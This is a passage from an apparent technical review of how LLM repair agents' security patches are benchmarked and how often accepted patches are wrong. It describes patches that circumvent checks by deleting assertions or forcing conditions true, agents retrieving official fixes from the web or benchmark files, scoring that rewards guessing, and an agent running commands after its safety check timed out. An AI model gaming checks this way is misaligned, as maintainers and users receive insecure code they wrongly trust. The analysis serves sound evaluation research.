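Tests like the one for `range()` offer a way to measure how often this happens. Maintainers often add tests with a security fix, and repair tools don't have access to them. Yu and colleagues collected 209 vulnerabilities that have such tests, from 20 projects, and published them as PVBench in March 2026. The most common types are null pointer dereferences (52), reachable assertions (40), heap overflows (34), uses of freed memory (32), integer overflows (26) and stack overflows (13). A reachable assertion lets an attacker violate one of the program's own internal checks, which makes the program abort.

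The maintainers' fix tests usually start from the PoV. The developers run it on the repaired program and write the correct result into the test. In 11 of the projects, the test compares the program's output with a stored copy. In four libraries, the test checks the return values of the calls that led to the fault. In the other five, mostly interpreters, the test is a script that checks, for example, that a call raises the right type of error.

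Three repair tools each tried to fix every flaw five times with GPT-4.1 and five times with Claude Sonnet 4. Both models date from spring 2025 and have since been replaced. Yu also led the work on one of the tools, PatchAgent. Of the 6,270 attempts, 2,952 passed the basic check, but 1,250 of those (42.3%) failed the maintainers' fix tests.

| Tool | Model | Attempts | Passed the basic check | Of these, failed the fix tests |
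|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchAgent | Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,045 | 873 | 350 (40%) |
| PatchAgent | GPT-4.1 | 1,045 | 798 | 333 (42%) |
| San2Patch | Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,045 | 432 | 215 (50%) |
| San2Patch | GPT-4.1 | 1,045 | 396 | 191 (48%) |
| SWE-agent | Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,045 | 303 | 98 (32%) |
| SWE-agent | GPT-4.1 | 1,045 | 150 | 63 (42%) |

The tools differ far more in how many of their patches pass the basic check than in what share of those patches are wrong. PatchAgent with Sonnet 4 passed the check nearly six times as often as SWE-agent with GPT-4.1, but the two had almost the same failure rate among patches that passed.

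For 65 of the 209 flaws (31%), every patch that passed the basic check also passed the fix tests. For 59 (28%), every patch that passed the basic check failed the fix tests, and the largest group of these flaws had between 7 and 12 such patches each. Another 71 had some patches that passed both and some that passed only the basic check, and 14 had no patch that passed the basic check. Yu and colleagues conclude that repairability depends mainly on the flaw and much less on the tool. However, the three tools ran the same two models, so they may share weaknesses that a newer model would not have.

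Patches for null pointer dereferences and stack overflows had high rates of false acceptance. Yu and colleagues suspect this is because the standard remedies, null checks and bounds checks, are easy to add and often treat only the symptom. Patches for integer overflows were fairly reliable, perhaps because the standard remedy for those, a larger data type, is often right. Patches for heap overflows and uses of freed memory were also more reliable. Passing patches were hardest to produce for reachable assertions, but the ones produced were more reliable than those for other types of flaw.

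### What the patches got wrong

Yu and colleagues then manually compared the patches with the developers' own. They sorted the 1,250 that failed the fix tests into three categories and the 1,702 that passed into four.

| Verdict | Patches | Share of all 2,952 |
|---|---|---|
| *Failed the fix tests* | | |
| Right place, but violates documented behaviour | 680 | 23.0% |
| Changes a different function from the developers' patch | 515 | 17.4% |
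| Poor coding practice | 55 | 1.9% |
| *Passed the fix tests* | | |
| Equivalent to the developers' patch | 1,266 | 42.9% |
| Works, but its correctness is less obvious | 208 | 7.0% |
| Works, but takes more time or memory | 56 | 1.9% |
| Circumvents a check | 172 | 5.8% |

More than half of the failed patches, 680 of 1,250, were in the right place but changed what the program was supposed to do. The `range()` patch belongs to this group. The next group, which Yu and colleagues call "incorrect root cause", is harder to interpret because their only criterion was that the patch changed a different function, which a correct patch can also do.

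The fix tests can also be too strict. One test for Exiv2, a tool that reads the data stored inside photographs, requires a particular exit code and the exact text of an error message. A patch that rejected the same malformed file with a different message would be just as safe but would fail the test. None of the three categories covers such patches, so some of the 42.3% may be patches that the fix tests wrongly rejected.

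Some patches also passed when they should not have. Of the patches that passed, 74% were equivalent to the developers' own: they changed the same function, had the same effect and used the same time and memory. Another 10% circumvented a check. For overflows, these patches often allocated a much bigger buffer without correcting the index that ran past its end. For reachable assertions, they deleted the assertion or set a variable just before it to make the condition true. Either way, the assertion no longer checks the program's state, and the cause of the invalid state remains.

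Counting those 172 as wrong raises the share of wrong patches among those that passed the basic check from 42% to 48%. Only 43% were equivalent to the developers' patches, and the remaining 9% worked but differed in quality. In one example from the Python interpreter, a cleanup routine read fields that the program had never filled in. The tool's patch set every field to null when the program created the object, which takes longer the more fields there are. The developers' patch recorded in a single step how many fields the program had filled, so that the cleanup stopped there, but users would rarely notice the difference.

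Fix tests exist only after somebody has written a correct fix, so Yu and colleagues recommend them for evaluating repair tools, not for use in repairing new flaws.

### When removal is the right repair

Sometimes the flaw is code with no legitimate use, and a correct patch deletes it. In March 2024, for example, an engineer discovered that two releases of the compression software xz, which many Linux systems use, contained a backdoor hidden by one of the project's own maintainers.

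A feature can also be too dangerous to keep. The Java logging library Log4j used to interpret certain strings in the text it logged, and an attacker who got such a string into a log could make the server load and run remote code. After an incomplete first fix in December 2021, the developers removed support for these strings in log messages.

During an active attack, administrators may accept losing a useful feature for a few days. In 2014 the OpenSSL project disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in a message that works much like the echo packet, and told users who could not upgrade immediately to recompile the library without that message. CodeMechanic's guards, which stop the program at the crash site, involve a similar trade-off. The administrator knows what has been switched off and can restore it when a proper fix arrives. If a model submits the same change as a finished repair, the administrator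 isn't told that anything has been switched off.

Developers also remove behaviour for reasons that have little to do with attacks. Before PHP 8.3, `range()` accepted almost anything, and `range([5], [8])`, which passes two arrays, returned an array containing the number 1. Banyard proposed raising an error for arrays and objects. He first examined about 450 calls to `range()` in the 1,000 most popular PHP packages, checked the less obvious ones by hand, and found that all seemed valid. The proposal then needed a two-thirds majority in a vote. The repair tool's patch also turned a combination of types into an error, but no one had checked whether anyone relied on that combination.

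Many correct security fixes also reject input. The test for one HDF5 flaw, written by that project's maintainers, requires the faulty call to return a failure code, and the Python maintainers' test for a flaw in `sys.remote_exec` requires the call to raise a type error. In another Python case, a script deleted a list of field names that every syntax tree object is supposed to have, and creating a new object then crashed the interpreter. The developers' fix treats the list as mandatory, so the interpreter no longer continues when it is missing.

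These cases make it hard to write a rule that penalises deletion. A deduction for every removed line would miss the tool's patch for `range()`, which only adds lines, and a ban on deletion-only patches would miss patch B. In the syntax tree case, the tool's patch added a null check to a general-purpose function where the crash occurred, and it failed the fix tests. The developers' fix removes more lines than it adds, so the deduction would favour the tool's patch.

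The penalty would have to depend on lost behaviour, so the trainer would need to know which behaviour the developers want to keep. Yu and colleagues avoided this problem in PVBench by including only flaws whose official fix left the program's set of functions unchanged. A trainer could select tasks this way and count any lost function against the patch. But the model would get no practice at removing backdoors or features like Log4j's lookups, and the method doesn't work for newly found flaws, which have no official fix yet. Trainers could instead make emergency mitigation a separate task, with instructions that name the feature the patch may disable and tests for everything else.

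## How often accepted security patches are wrong

The wrong-patch rates in PVBench and in the review of the AI Cyber Challenge flaws are for models from early 2025. In the second half of 2026, several groups repeated the measurement with newer models. Patches from the best of these stop almost every known exploit, so replaying the PoV alone is no longer a good way to distinguish between the top models.

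### The saturation of SEC-bench

SEC-bench is a benchmark of 300 repair tasks in C and C++ programs, with vulnerabilities drawn from OSS-Fuzz and public vulnerability records. Each task gives the agent the vulnerable code, a sanitizer report, a PoV and the commands for testing a patch. The score depends only on whether the PoV still triggers an error. In *PATCHBENCH*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol on SEC-bench, with a limit of $5 per task. It passed 292 tasks (97.3%), leaving only eight on which another agent could improve.

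Shen and colleagues found that the agent had edited a function on the crash stack in 81% of cases. For 92 of the tasks, the developers' fix was outside the crash stack, yet 64% of the agent's patches for those tasks passed by changing a crash-stack function. A patch in a different place from the developers' isn't necessarily wrong, but a guard at the crash site is most likely to hide the real defect in cases like these.

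One SEC-bench task comes from mruby, a small Ruby interpreter. Its compiler passes up to 14 arguments separately and packs 15 or more into an array. A wrong constant in one condition left 15 arguments unpacked, so the virtual machine treated the first argument as the packed array and read memory out of bounds. The developers corrected the compiler's condition. An agent's patch instead made the virtual machine check that the first argument was an array. That stops the PoV, but similar code for slicing arrays still reads out of bounds. If the first argument is itself an array, the check passes and the program uses that array as the whole argument list, returning a wrong answer without an error.

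### Stricter checks

Shen and colleagues built their benchmark, PatchBench, only from flaws whose fix lies off the crash stack. They moved each flaw into the newest version of its project where it could be inserted, rewrote the surrounding code so that the published fix no longer applied, and prepared a reference patch by hand. PatchBench has 213 tasks from 32 projects. To solve a task, a patch must stop a family of related PoVs, which fuzzers generate from the original PoV. On harmless inputs, it must produce the same output as the reference patch and cause no new sanitizer errors. It must also pass every unit test that the reference version passes.

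Across 11 combinations of agent and model, 83.1% of attempts stopped the original PoV, but only 45.3% solved the task. Four of the agents stopped nearly the same share of PoVs, between 96.2% and 98.1%, but solved between 42.3% and 59.2% of the tasks.

Ranking the agents by PoVs stopped also put them in the wrong order. OpenHands, an open-source agent framework, ranked fourth by PoVs stopped when it ran OpenAI's GPT-5, but eighth by tasks solved. It stopped 96.2% of PoVs with GPT-5 and 77.9% with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, but solved slightly more tasks with Gemini, 44.1% against 42.3%.

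Comparing outputs with a reference can reject good patches, because two correct programs may differ in details. Shen and colleagues therefore read all 18 Codex patches that had failed only the output comparison, and found that none of them fixed the vulnerability. They also found that 7.1% of the Codex patches that passed every check left part of the root cause in place. The percentages imply that Codex stopped the PoV on 207 tasks and that 81 of those patches failed the stricter checks. Including the nine or so that passed wrongly, about 43% of the 207 patches were wrong.

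In *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, Le, Shi and Xing (2026) judged patches by the maintainers' fix tests, as PVBench does. Shi and Xing also worked on PVBench, so the two studies are not fully independent. The new study covers more languages, with 112 bugs from 84 projects, of which 62 are in Go, 25 in Rust and 25 in C or C++. After each repair, the researchers rebuilt the program, replayed the PoV ten times, and ran the regression tests and then the fix tests.

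The newest model tested, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, stopped the PoV for 101 of the 112 bugs (90.2%) and passed the maintainers' fix tests for 68 (60.7%). About a third of the patches that stopped the PoV (33 of 101) therefore failed the fix tests. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* reports a failure rate of roughly four in ten because it counts all 112 bugs, including the 11 for which the model never stopped the PoV.

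The projects' regression tests barely helped separate these patches, since about 95% of Opus 4.7's attempts passed them. The fix tests can be too strict, as in PVBench, so some of the 33 patches may be acceptable. Le, Shi and Xing ran each experiment only once, which makes differences of a few points unreliable.

### What newer models have improved

Both studies ran older and newer models in the same agent framework, which allows a comparison between model generations. The last column of the table is calculated from the published percentages.

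| Study and framework | Model | Stopped the PoV | Passed the stricter tests | Wrong share of patches that stopped the PoV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Le, Shi and Xing, OpenCode | Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 43.8% | 44% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 48.2% | 43% |
| | Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 60.7% | 33% |
| Shen and colleagues, OpenHands | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.9% | 38.0% | 56% |
| | Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.0% | 47.9% | 48% |
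| | GPT-5 | 96.2% | 42.3% | 56% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 58.2% | 41% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 31.5% | 46% |
| | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 44.1% | 43% |

Newer models stop more crashes in every comparison. They also write better patches, but the PoV score can understate the improvement. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the score rose by only 2 points while the share of tasks solved rose by 16. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped eight more crashes than Sonnet 4.0, but the share of its passing patches that were wrong stayed almost the same.

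Shen and colleagues raised the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task for the best agent from each model family, but the agents solved only slightly more tasks. Codex rose from 59.2% of tasks solved to 61.5% and stopped improving after $15, while the other two gained 1.4 and 2.3 percentage points. Sixty-seven of the 213 tasks were not solved by any agent.

The most common kind of failed patch added a local guard near the place that the sanitizer reported. Such patches made up 41 of Codex's 81 failures and a similar share of the other agents'. In the chemistry library RDKit, for example, Codex enlarged a buffer just before the overflow, but the malformed values still reached other arrays further on, and other inputs overflowed those. The agents also made changes that stopped every known crash but altered valid results. In the 3D model importer Assimp, a loop skipped a face of a model without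 advancing its counter. Claude Code rewrote the loop with a new counter, which prevented the overflow but changed the number of faces in the output.

Shen and colleagues also ran the specialised repair systems of the top three teams in the AI Cyber Challenge on current models, and all three solved fewer tasks than the three leading general-purpose agents. Team Atlanta's Atlantis solved 48.4% of the tasks with a budget of up to $20, Trail of Bits' Buttercup 42.7% and Theori's RoboDuck 29.6%. This may be partly because their builders designed them around weaker models. One component of Atlantis, for example, limits every patch to a single function. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) tested ten combinations of framework and model on 63 crashes from the competition's final. By Shen and colleagues' account, it found that general-purpose agents with the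 best models now patch those flaws well, and that the choice of model matters more than the choice of framework.

### Finding the flaw as well as fixing it

Agents in these studies start with a PoV, a sanitizer report or a description of the bug. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) gives them only a code repository and a description of what the system does and which attackers it has to withstand. The agent has to find the flaw, and sometimes several instances of it, without knowing how many there are. The 250 tasks span eight languages and 185 types of weakness, including errors in access control, cryptography and logging that no sanitizer detects. For each task, the researchers planted new vulnerabilities in a real open-source project.

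The rule for counting a patch has the same form as the basic check:

$$R = S\cdot F,$$

where $S$ is 1 if the patch blocks the exploits for the planted flaws and $F$ is 1 if the functionality tests still pass. The difference is in how much work went into $S$ and $F$. The researchers wrote exploits and tests for each task, then had panels of language models inspect patched repositories and compare their verdicts with the program's. People reviewed the disagreements. Where the program had accepted an incomplete repair, the researchers added a further probe, and where it had assumed that a fix would look like the reference patch, they replaced that check with one of behaviour. The program must also reject the published fix for the project's original, real vulnerability, so that a model cannot pass by remembering it. The language models have no say in the final score.

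Each of eleven models made four attempts per task. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average success rate at 67.1%, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder (66.1%), Gemini 4 Argon (65.0%) and GPT-6 Astra (64.2%). Opus 5.5 solved 79.2% of tasks in at least one of its four attempts. An attempt counts as a failure if the provider's safety filter declined the request, so the scores partly reflect company policy.

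CWE-bench reports no rate of wrong patches among those it accepts, because nobody has published a second, independent check of them. Counting the best of four attempts also makes it more likely that any remaining leniency earns an agent credit for a wrong patch. If the program accepted a wrong patch on 3% of attempts at a task an agent cannot solve, the agent would still get credit for that task $1-0.97^4$, or about 11%, of the time.

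### Six complex vulnerabilities

The most discouraging figures of 2026 come from 1Password, which sells password managers. Its researchers picked six vulnerabilities whose complete fixes required changes in several files, functions or code paths. The affected programs were the Linux kernel, Chrome, the mail server Exim, the message broker ActiveMQ, the Java library Spring AI and Google's Gemini CLI. The vulnerabilities became public so recently that the models had probably not seen the fixes in training.

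In the experiment described in 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each wrote 540 patches for every vulnerability, 20 for each combination of three environments and nine prompts. Some prompts contained correct information about the cause and the right repair, and others contained errors. The researchers discarded 400 of the 6,480 patches because the model seemed to have looked for the official fix, and analysed the other 6,080.

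Only 26.0% of the patches removed the vulnerability without harming anything else, compared with an expected success rate above 67%. Another 20.1% removed it but changed unrelated behaviour, for example by rejecting valid input. The remaining 53.9% left the vulnerability open, introduced a new one, or did both. Giving the model only correct guidance raised the share of clean fixes only to 31%, while wrong information about the root cause or the direction of the fix lowered it to 15%.

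More than a third of the patches that removed the vulnerability were fragile, meaning they blocked the path to the dangerous operation but left the operation in place. Spring AI, for example, passed user input to a component that could execute expressions, and both models often patched this by escaping certain characters in the input. A robust fix replaces the component with a restricted version that cannot run dangerous expressions, whatever characters an attacker uses.

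1Password's research page, *Closing the gap between assumption and reality*, reports that 17% of all patches were robust fixes. eSecurityPlanet's *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time* quotes Keith Hoodlet, who led the research, as saying that 17% of the *clean* patches were robust, which would be only about 4% of the total. The first version is much more likely, because removing a third of 26% leaves roughly 17%.

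### The dispute over the grader

The 6,080 patches were too many to review by hand in a reasonable time, and 1Password's announcement does not explain how accurate its grading was. Section 2.8 of the paper behind the announcement reports that the automatic grade matched the researchers' own review 65.9% of the time. *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*, a hostile post on the blog flyingpenguin, argues that the paper addresses accuracy badly. According to the post, the two models under test graded their own and each other's patches.

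The blog's most specific charge concerns the Linux vulnerability. The graders compared each patch with the maintainers' official fix, which contained an off-by-one error, and their answer key left out the correction made one commit later. According to the blog, section 4.4 reports that 248 of 783 patches for this vulnerability reproduced the error and that the graders noticed it in only 24. A structural comparison with the corrected fix found the 248 without using the graders. 1Password has released all its patches, so others can repeat the count. For the Chrome flaw, the blog says section 4.9 reports that around 40% of the patches with the right general design moved the vulnerability into another function, and that the graders accepted many of these as clean.

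If the 65.9% is right, the headline figure is very imprecise. Let $a$ be the share of all patches that the grader wrongly called clean, and $b$ the share that were clean but received another grade. The true share of clean fixes is then

$$26.0\% - a + b,\qquad\text{where } a+b\le 34.1\%.$$

Even if the reviewed patches were typical of the rest, the true share of accepted patches that are wrong could be anywhere from close to zero to 60%, because it is unknown which way the grader erred.

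Both documented errors, though, make the patches look better than they were. The blog gives the paper's rate of new vulnerabilities as 4.5%, or about 274 patches. Adding the 224 off-by-one errors that the graders missed would raise it to at most 8.2%. If the graders had marked all 224 of those patches clean, correcting them would lower the share of clean fixes from 26.0% to 22.3%. These corrections cover only part of the problem for two of the six vulnerabilities. They support the blog's claim that the published numbers are wrong, but the corrected numbers are worse for the models.

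The blog's comparison of good and bad guidance is less reliable. It gives success rates of 65.0% with good guidance and 15.2% with bad, whereas 1Password gives 31% and 15%. The two sources may be counting different things under good guidance, so the 50-point difference that the blog calls robust needs an explanation before anyone relies on it.

1Password's study has no human baseline, so it cannot show that models patch these flaws worse than people would. The kernel maintainers' first fix was also defective. 1Password has since updated the paper and acknowledges feedback that its default tool settings and cost limits may have held the agents back.

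### Memorised fixes, build instructions and timeouts

Most benchmarks use old, public vulnerabilities, whose official fixes a model may have memorised. To estimate how often agents reproduce such fixes, Shen and colleagues built a similarity score called DiffBLEU. It compares the changed lines of two patches and the control and data flow around them, ignoring comments and the wording of messages. They set a threshold of 0.75 using 100 pairs of patches that three researchers had labelled as similar or not. On another 100 pairs, that threshold produced no false positives.

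On SEC-bench, 22% to 28% of the patches from three agents were above the threshold. When the same models received only the vulnerable code and could not explore the repository or run anything, the average share fell from 25% to 11%. On PatchBench, where the flaws were moved and the code rewritten, 0% to 1.4% of the patches were above the threshold.

The pattern fits memorisation but does not prove it. A missing bounds check often has one natural repair, and an agent that can run the program is more likely to find it. PatchBench's tasks are also harder. About 40% of the patches there changed entirely different places from the reference, and they would have scored low whether or not the models remembered anything. To the extent that models do recall official fixes, the share of wrong patches measured on old flaws will underestimate the share on new ones. Le, Shi and Xing add that recall can't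 explain most of the success on their bugs, since a model that had memorised the maintainers' fix would usually pass the maintainers' tests too.

Some agents also find the official fix on the web, in the project's version history or in the benchmark's own files, so their scores measure the ability to find a fix rather than write one.

The instructions an agent receives can change its score as much as a new model does. Le, Shi and Xing ran Claude Sonnet 4.0 on all 112 bugs with and without the scripts for building and testing each project. For the C and C++ bugs, the scripts raised the share of PoVs stopped from 72% to 92%, because these projects use many different build systems and an agent has to work out which one applies. The share passing the fix tests rose only from 28% to 36% (seven bugs to nine). The scripts made no clear difference for Go, where nearly every project builds with the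 same command.

The form of the PoV also matters. When Sonnet 4.0 could read a Go program that triggers the bug, its patches stopped 95.2% of the PoVs, up from 69.4% without the program, and passed the fix tests for 48.4% of the bugs, up from 41.9%. For C and C++, giving the model the PoV as a file of raw bytes changed neither rate. A Go program shows which function the attacker calls and the expected result, while a few hundred bytes of malformed image data add little to the sanitizer's report, which the model already had.

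Timeouts can make a capable agent look weak. Le, Shi and Xing noticed that Claude Code sometimes took tens of minutes longer than its commands needed. Before each shell command, it sent a request to a second, smaller model to check that the command was safe. Their server did not offer that model, so each request took about 120 seconds to time out, and Claude Code then ran the command anyway. Thirty commands would add an hour. The delay is longest on large projects because they need the most commands, and a benchmark with a time limit would record runs that exceed it as failures to repair.

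A scoring script can also reject a correct patch. In the Go web framework Fiber, an agent fixed a flaw correctly and then extended an existing test to cover it. The maintainers had edited the same test file in their own fix, so the script could not apply their changes and recorded a failure. Le, Shi and Xing saw such conflicts in up to about 32% of the cases in one full run. They now restore the affected test files before adding the maintainers' version.

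### Why the figures cannot be averaged

The table sets the 2026 results beside PVBench and the review of the AI Cyber Challenge flaws.

| Study | Models | What had accepted the patches | Who or what judged them | Share found wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Park and colleagues (AI Cyber Challenge flaws) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Basic check, for 53 and 57 flaws | Two human reviewers | 38% and 46% |
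| Yu and colleagues (PVBench) | GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 | Basic check, 2,952 patches | Maintainers' fix tests | 42% |
| Shen and colleagues, best agent | GPT-5.6 Sol | One PoV, 207 patches | More PoVs, output comparison, unit tests | 39% |
| Shen and colleagues, all 11 agents | Several | One PoV, about 1,950 patches | The same | 45% |
| Le, Shi and Xing | Claude Opus 4.7 | One PoV, 101 patches | Maintainers' fix tests | 33% |
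| 1Password | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 | Nothing; all 6,080 patches counted | Language models, according to flyingpenguin | 54% did not fix the flaw or added one; 20% more changed behaviour |
| Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues | Eleven models | Exploits and functionality tests | Nobody | Not measured |

Several of the rates are close to 40%, but they measure different things, so an average would be misleading. 1Password's 54% is a share of all the patches the models wrote, including patches that a PoV replay might have rejected, so it is weak evidence about accepted patches. The AI Cyber Challenge review counts flaws rather than patches.

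The checks that accepted the patches also differ. PVBench's patches had already passed the regression tests, while PatchBench runs unit tests only when it later judges the patches. Running them before acceptance would have caught some of the patches that PatchBench counts as wrongly accepted. Codex failed the unit tests on about 22 of the 213 tasks. At most six of those 22 patches can have failed to stop the PoV, so between 32% and 34% of the Codex patches that passed both the PoV and the unit tests would be wrong. A harder filter lowers the rate further. Among patches that had also survived PoVs from twelve hours of fuzzing, Wang and colleagues' reviewers found that 19% fixed only the symptom, although their count did not include every kind of mistake.

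The choice of flaws may affect the share of wrong patches more than anything else. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was tested in both Le, Shi and Xing's study and PatchBench. Of its patches that stopped the PoV, 43% were wrong in one and 56% in the other, but the two used different flaws, frameworks and tests. PatchBench contains only flaws whose fix lies off the crash stack, and such flaws made up 92 of the 300 tasks in SEC-bench. If 39% of the accepted patches for these flaws were wrong, and 15% for the rest, about 22% would be wrong in a collection with SEC-bench's mixture. The 15% is invented, because nobody has applied PatchBench's validation to the easier flaws, but the share of wrong patches in everyday repair work depends on the real figure for those flaws.

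An average weighted by the number of patches would be no better. It would give 1Password's 6,080 patches sixty times the weight of Le, Shi and Xing's 101, although 1Password's cover only six vulnerabilities and Le, Shi and Xing's cover 101. Repeated attempts at one vulnerability show how reliably a model handles it but add almost nothing about others, and 1Password reports that its results varied widely between vulnerabilities.

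## Checking a patch by attacking it again

Most of the wrong patches in these studies stopped the one PoV the agent knew about. A stricter check is to attack the patched program again with inputs the agent has not seen. These may be variants of the original crashing input, inputs generated by fuzzing the patched program, or new exploits written by a language model.

### Variants of the original crash

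A variant PoV triggers the same flaw as the original PoV with a different input. In the echo server, a 301-byte packet is a variant of the 300-byte one, and it defeats patch B. The variants need to be generated only once per flaw. A script can then replay them against every candidate patch, usually in seconds.

Random changes to a structured file tend to produce input that the program rejects before it reaches the flawed code. *ContraFix* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore has a language model change meaningful fields, such as the sizes and counts in a video file, and leave headers and checksums intact. It then runs each new input and sorts it by the result. If the sanitizer reports the same type of error in the same project function as in the original crash, the input is a same-crash variant.

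Inputs that don't crash the program are also useful if they reach the same place in the code. ContraFix records the values of variables there in crashing and non-crashing runs and looks for a condition that separates the two. For one flaw in the mruby interpreter, a call with 62 arguments fit on the virtual machine's stack and a call with 63 did not. From this, ContraFix derived the requirement that the patch ensure there is enough stack space before the first access.

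ContraFix accepts a patch if the project builds, the regression tests pass, and neither the PoV nor any variant that caused the same crash still triggers the flaw. With GPT-5-mini, it produced accepted patches for 184 of 200 flaws from SEC-bench, at an average cost of 32 cents per flaw. Two reviewers who didn't know which tool had written the patches judged 107 of the 184 correct (58.2%), 44 incomplete (23.9%) and 33 harmful to valid behaviour (17.9%).

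The reviewers also read 150 patches by Agenticrepair, the strongest competing tool. These patches had passed only the benchmark's own checks, and more than half broke valid behaviour. Among the rest, 32% were incomplete, compared with 29% for ContraFix. The two tools used different models, but the comparison gives little evidence that replaying variants made incomplete fixes less common.

This is partly because same-crash variants, by definition, crash in the same function as the PoV, so a guard in that function may stop the PoV and all its variants. In the multimedia library GPAC, for example, ContraFix guarded the function that adds a sample size to a table, but not two other functions that update the same table and needed the same guard.

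### The scoring rule of the AI Cyber Challenge

Inputs from several independent attackers are likely to be more varied. In the semifinal of the AI Cyber Challenge, a team had to submit each patch against a PoV it had found itself. Zhang, Park and colleagues explain that this disadvantaged systems that were good at patching but poor at finding flaws. The organisers changed the rule for the final. Under DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), a team could submit a patch without any PoV, but the patch counted as a repair only if it stopped every PoV for that flaw from any team or the organisers.

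The organisers assembled the set of PoVs for each flaw after the deadline, so no system could tailor its patches to its rivals' attacks. In *Two-year Recap*, lkmidas, a member of the finalist team 42-b3yond-6ug, points out that a patch could stop its own team's PoV and still fail against another team's.

The protection varied from flaw to flaw. In DARPA's hypothetical example round, one flaw has five PoVs, from three teams and the organisers, and another has a single PoV, from the one team that found it. A patch for the second flaw faces only the basic check.

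Grouping the PoVs was also difficult. If the organisers put PoVs for two different flaws in one group, a patch that correctly fixed only one of them would fail. lkmidas reports that his team tried both the organisers' method of matching call stacks and a language model, and that each sometimes merged flaws with different root causes. The organisers combined stack matching with other methods, including one based on their own reference patches, so their final groups may have been better.

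A PoV earned up to 2 points and a patch up to 6. Both values fell steadily to half by the deadline, and a patch also had to pass functional tests, some of which the organisers had written. The organisers then multiplied a team's points for each challenge, meaning one version of one project, by an accuracy multiplier:

$$M = 1-(1-r)^4,\qquad r=\frac{a}{a+w}.$$

Here $a$ is the number of accurate submissions in that challenge and $w$ is the number of inaccurate ones, including patches that did not build, patches that repaired no flaw and surplus patches for the same flaw. A patch that built but failed the functional tests scored nothing and did not affect accuracy, because developers normally revise a patch after a failed test run.

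Suppose a team earns 8 points for one good PoV and one correct patch, both at full value, and also submits some wrong patches in the same challenge.

| Wrong patches | Accuracy $r$ | Multiplier $M$ | Score | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.000 | 8.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 67% | 0.988 | 7.90 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.938 | 7.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 40% | 0.870 | 6.96 | 1.04 |
| 5 | 29% | 0.740 | 5.92 | 2.08 |
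| 10 | 17% | 0.518 | 4.14 | 3.86 |

An accuracy of 50% therefore lowers the score by 6%, and an accuracy of 40% lowers it by 13%. The first wrong patch takes off only a tenth of a point, compared with the 6 points awarded for a correct one.

This makes guessing attractive. Take a team that has only a PoV, worth 2 points, and a patch that is correct with probability $p$. Submitting the patch gains 6 points if it is right. If it is wrong, accuracy falls to 50% and the team loses $2\cdot(1/2)^4 = 0.125$ points. The guess is worthwhile whenever

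$$6p > 0.125\,(1-p),$$

that is, whenever $p$ is above about 2%. A team with no accurate submission in a challenge has nothing to lose, because its score there is zero anyway.

The rule discouraged long series of guesses, though less than one might expect. A team with a good PoV, a correct patch and 26 wrong ones would score slightly more than a team that submitted only the PoV. But the guessing team would not know before the deadline whether any of its patches was right, and if all were wrong it would lose most of the 2 points for its PoV.

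DARPA also awarded a bonus for linking a PoV to the patch that fixed it. The bonus was half the points the two earned together. Read literally, the guide required only that the patch stop the linked PoV. Patch B would earn nothing as a patch, but linking it to the 300-byte packet would earn a point.

The teams responded to the penalty differently. According to lkmidas, 42-b3yond-6ug added two components shortly before the final to filter out duplicates. They tested each patch against the PoVs of other apparent bugs, and if two patches stopped each other's PoVs, the system submitted only one. Theori submitted far more freely and finished in the top three despite its low accuracy. The multiplier applied to each challenge separately, so a burst of bad patches in one project did not reduce the score in another.

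This source of variants was expensive. The seven finalists had a combined budget of $945,000 for computing and model use, although the money also paid for finding the flaws and writing the patches.

### Fuzzing the patched program

All the PoVs above crash the original program. But a patch can introduce a new flaw that affects only inputs the original handled correctly, so no collection of old PoVs will include those inputs. Finding them requires attacking the patched program.

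The usual check is to build the patched program with a sanitizer, give a fuzzer the PoV and its variants as starting inputs, and let it run for a fixed time. If the fuzzer finds a crash caused by the old flaw or by the patch, the check rejects the patch. Shellphish, whose counted patches in the final were all accurate, included a five-minute run of this kind.

A short run gives a random result. Suppose the fuzzer finds a way past a certain bad patch after 20 minutes on average, at a constant rate. The chance that it succeeds within $T$ minutes is

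$$1-e^{-T/20},$$

which is 22% for five minutes and 95% for an hour. The bad patch would pass 78% of the five-minute runs and fail the others, so its reward would depend mostly on luck. Trainers can reduce the variation by fixing the fuzzer's random seed and counting executions instead of minutes, but this makes the check more repeatable without making it more thorough.

Longer fuzzing runs take a lot of compute at the scale of training. Fuzzing 100,000 patches on one processor core each takes about 8,300 core-hours at five minutes per patch and 100,000 core-hours at an hour per patch. Replaying the variants first and fuzzing only the patches that survive would reduce the compute needed.

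Extra time doesn't help if no harness reaches the relevant code, and some projects have far fewer harnesses than others. Zhang, Park and colleagues count 55 harnesses in the competition for the network library nDPI, which has 136,000 lines of code, and one for Mongoose, which has 364,000.

Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026) add in *The History Is the Detector* that dynamic testing needs an oracle that recognises the flaw. For example, a program may carry on normally after a successful command injection, in which the attacker gets it to run a command of their choice.

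### P2Patch

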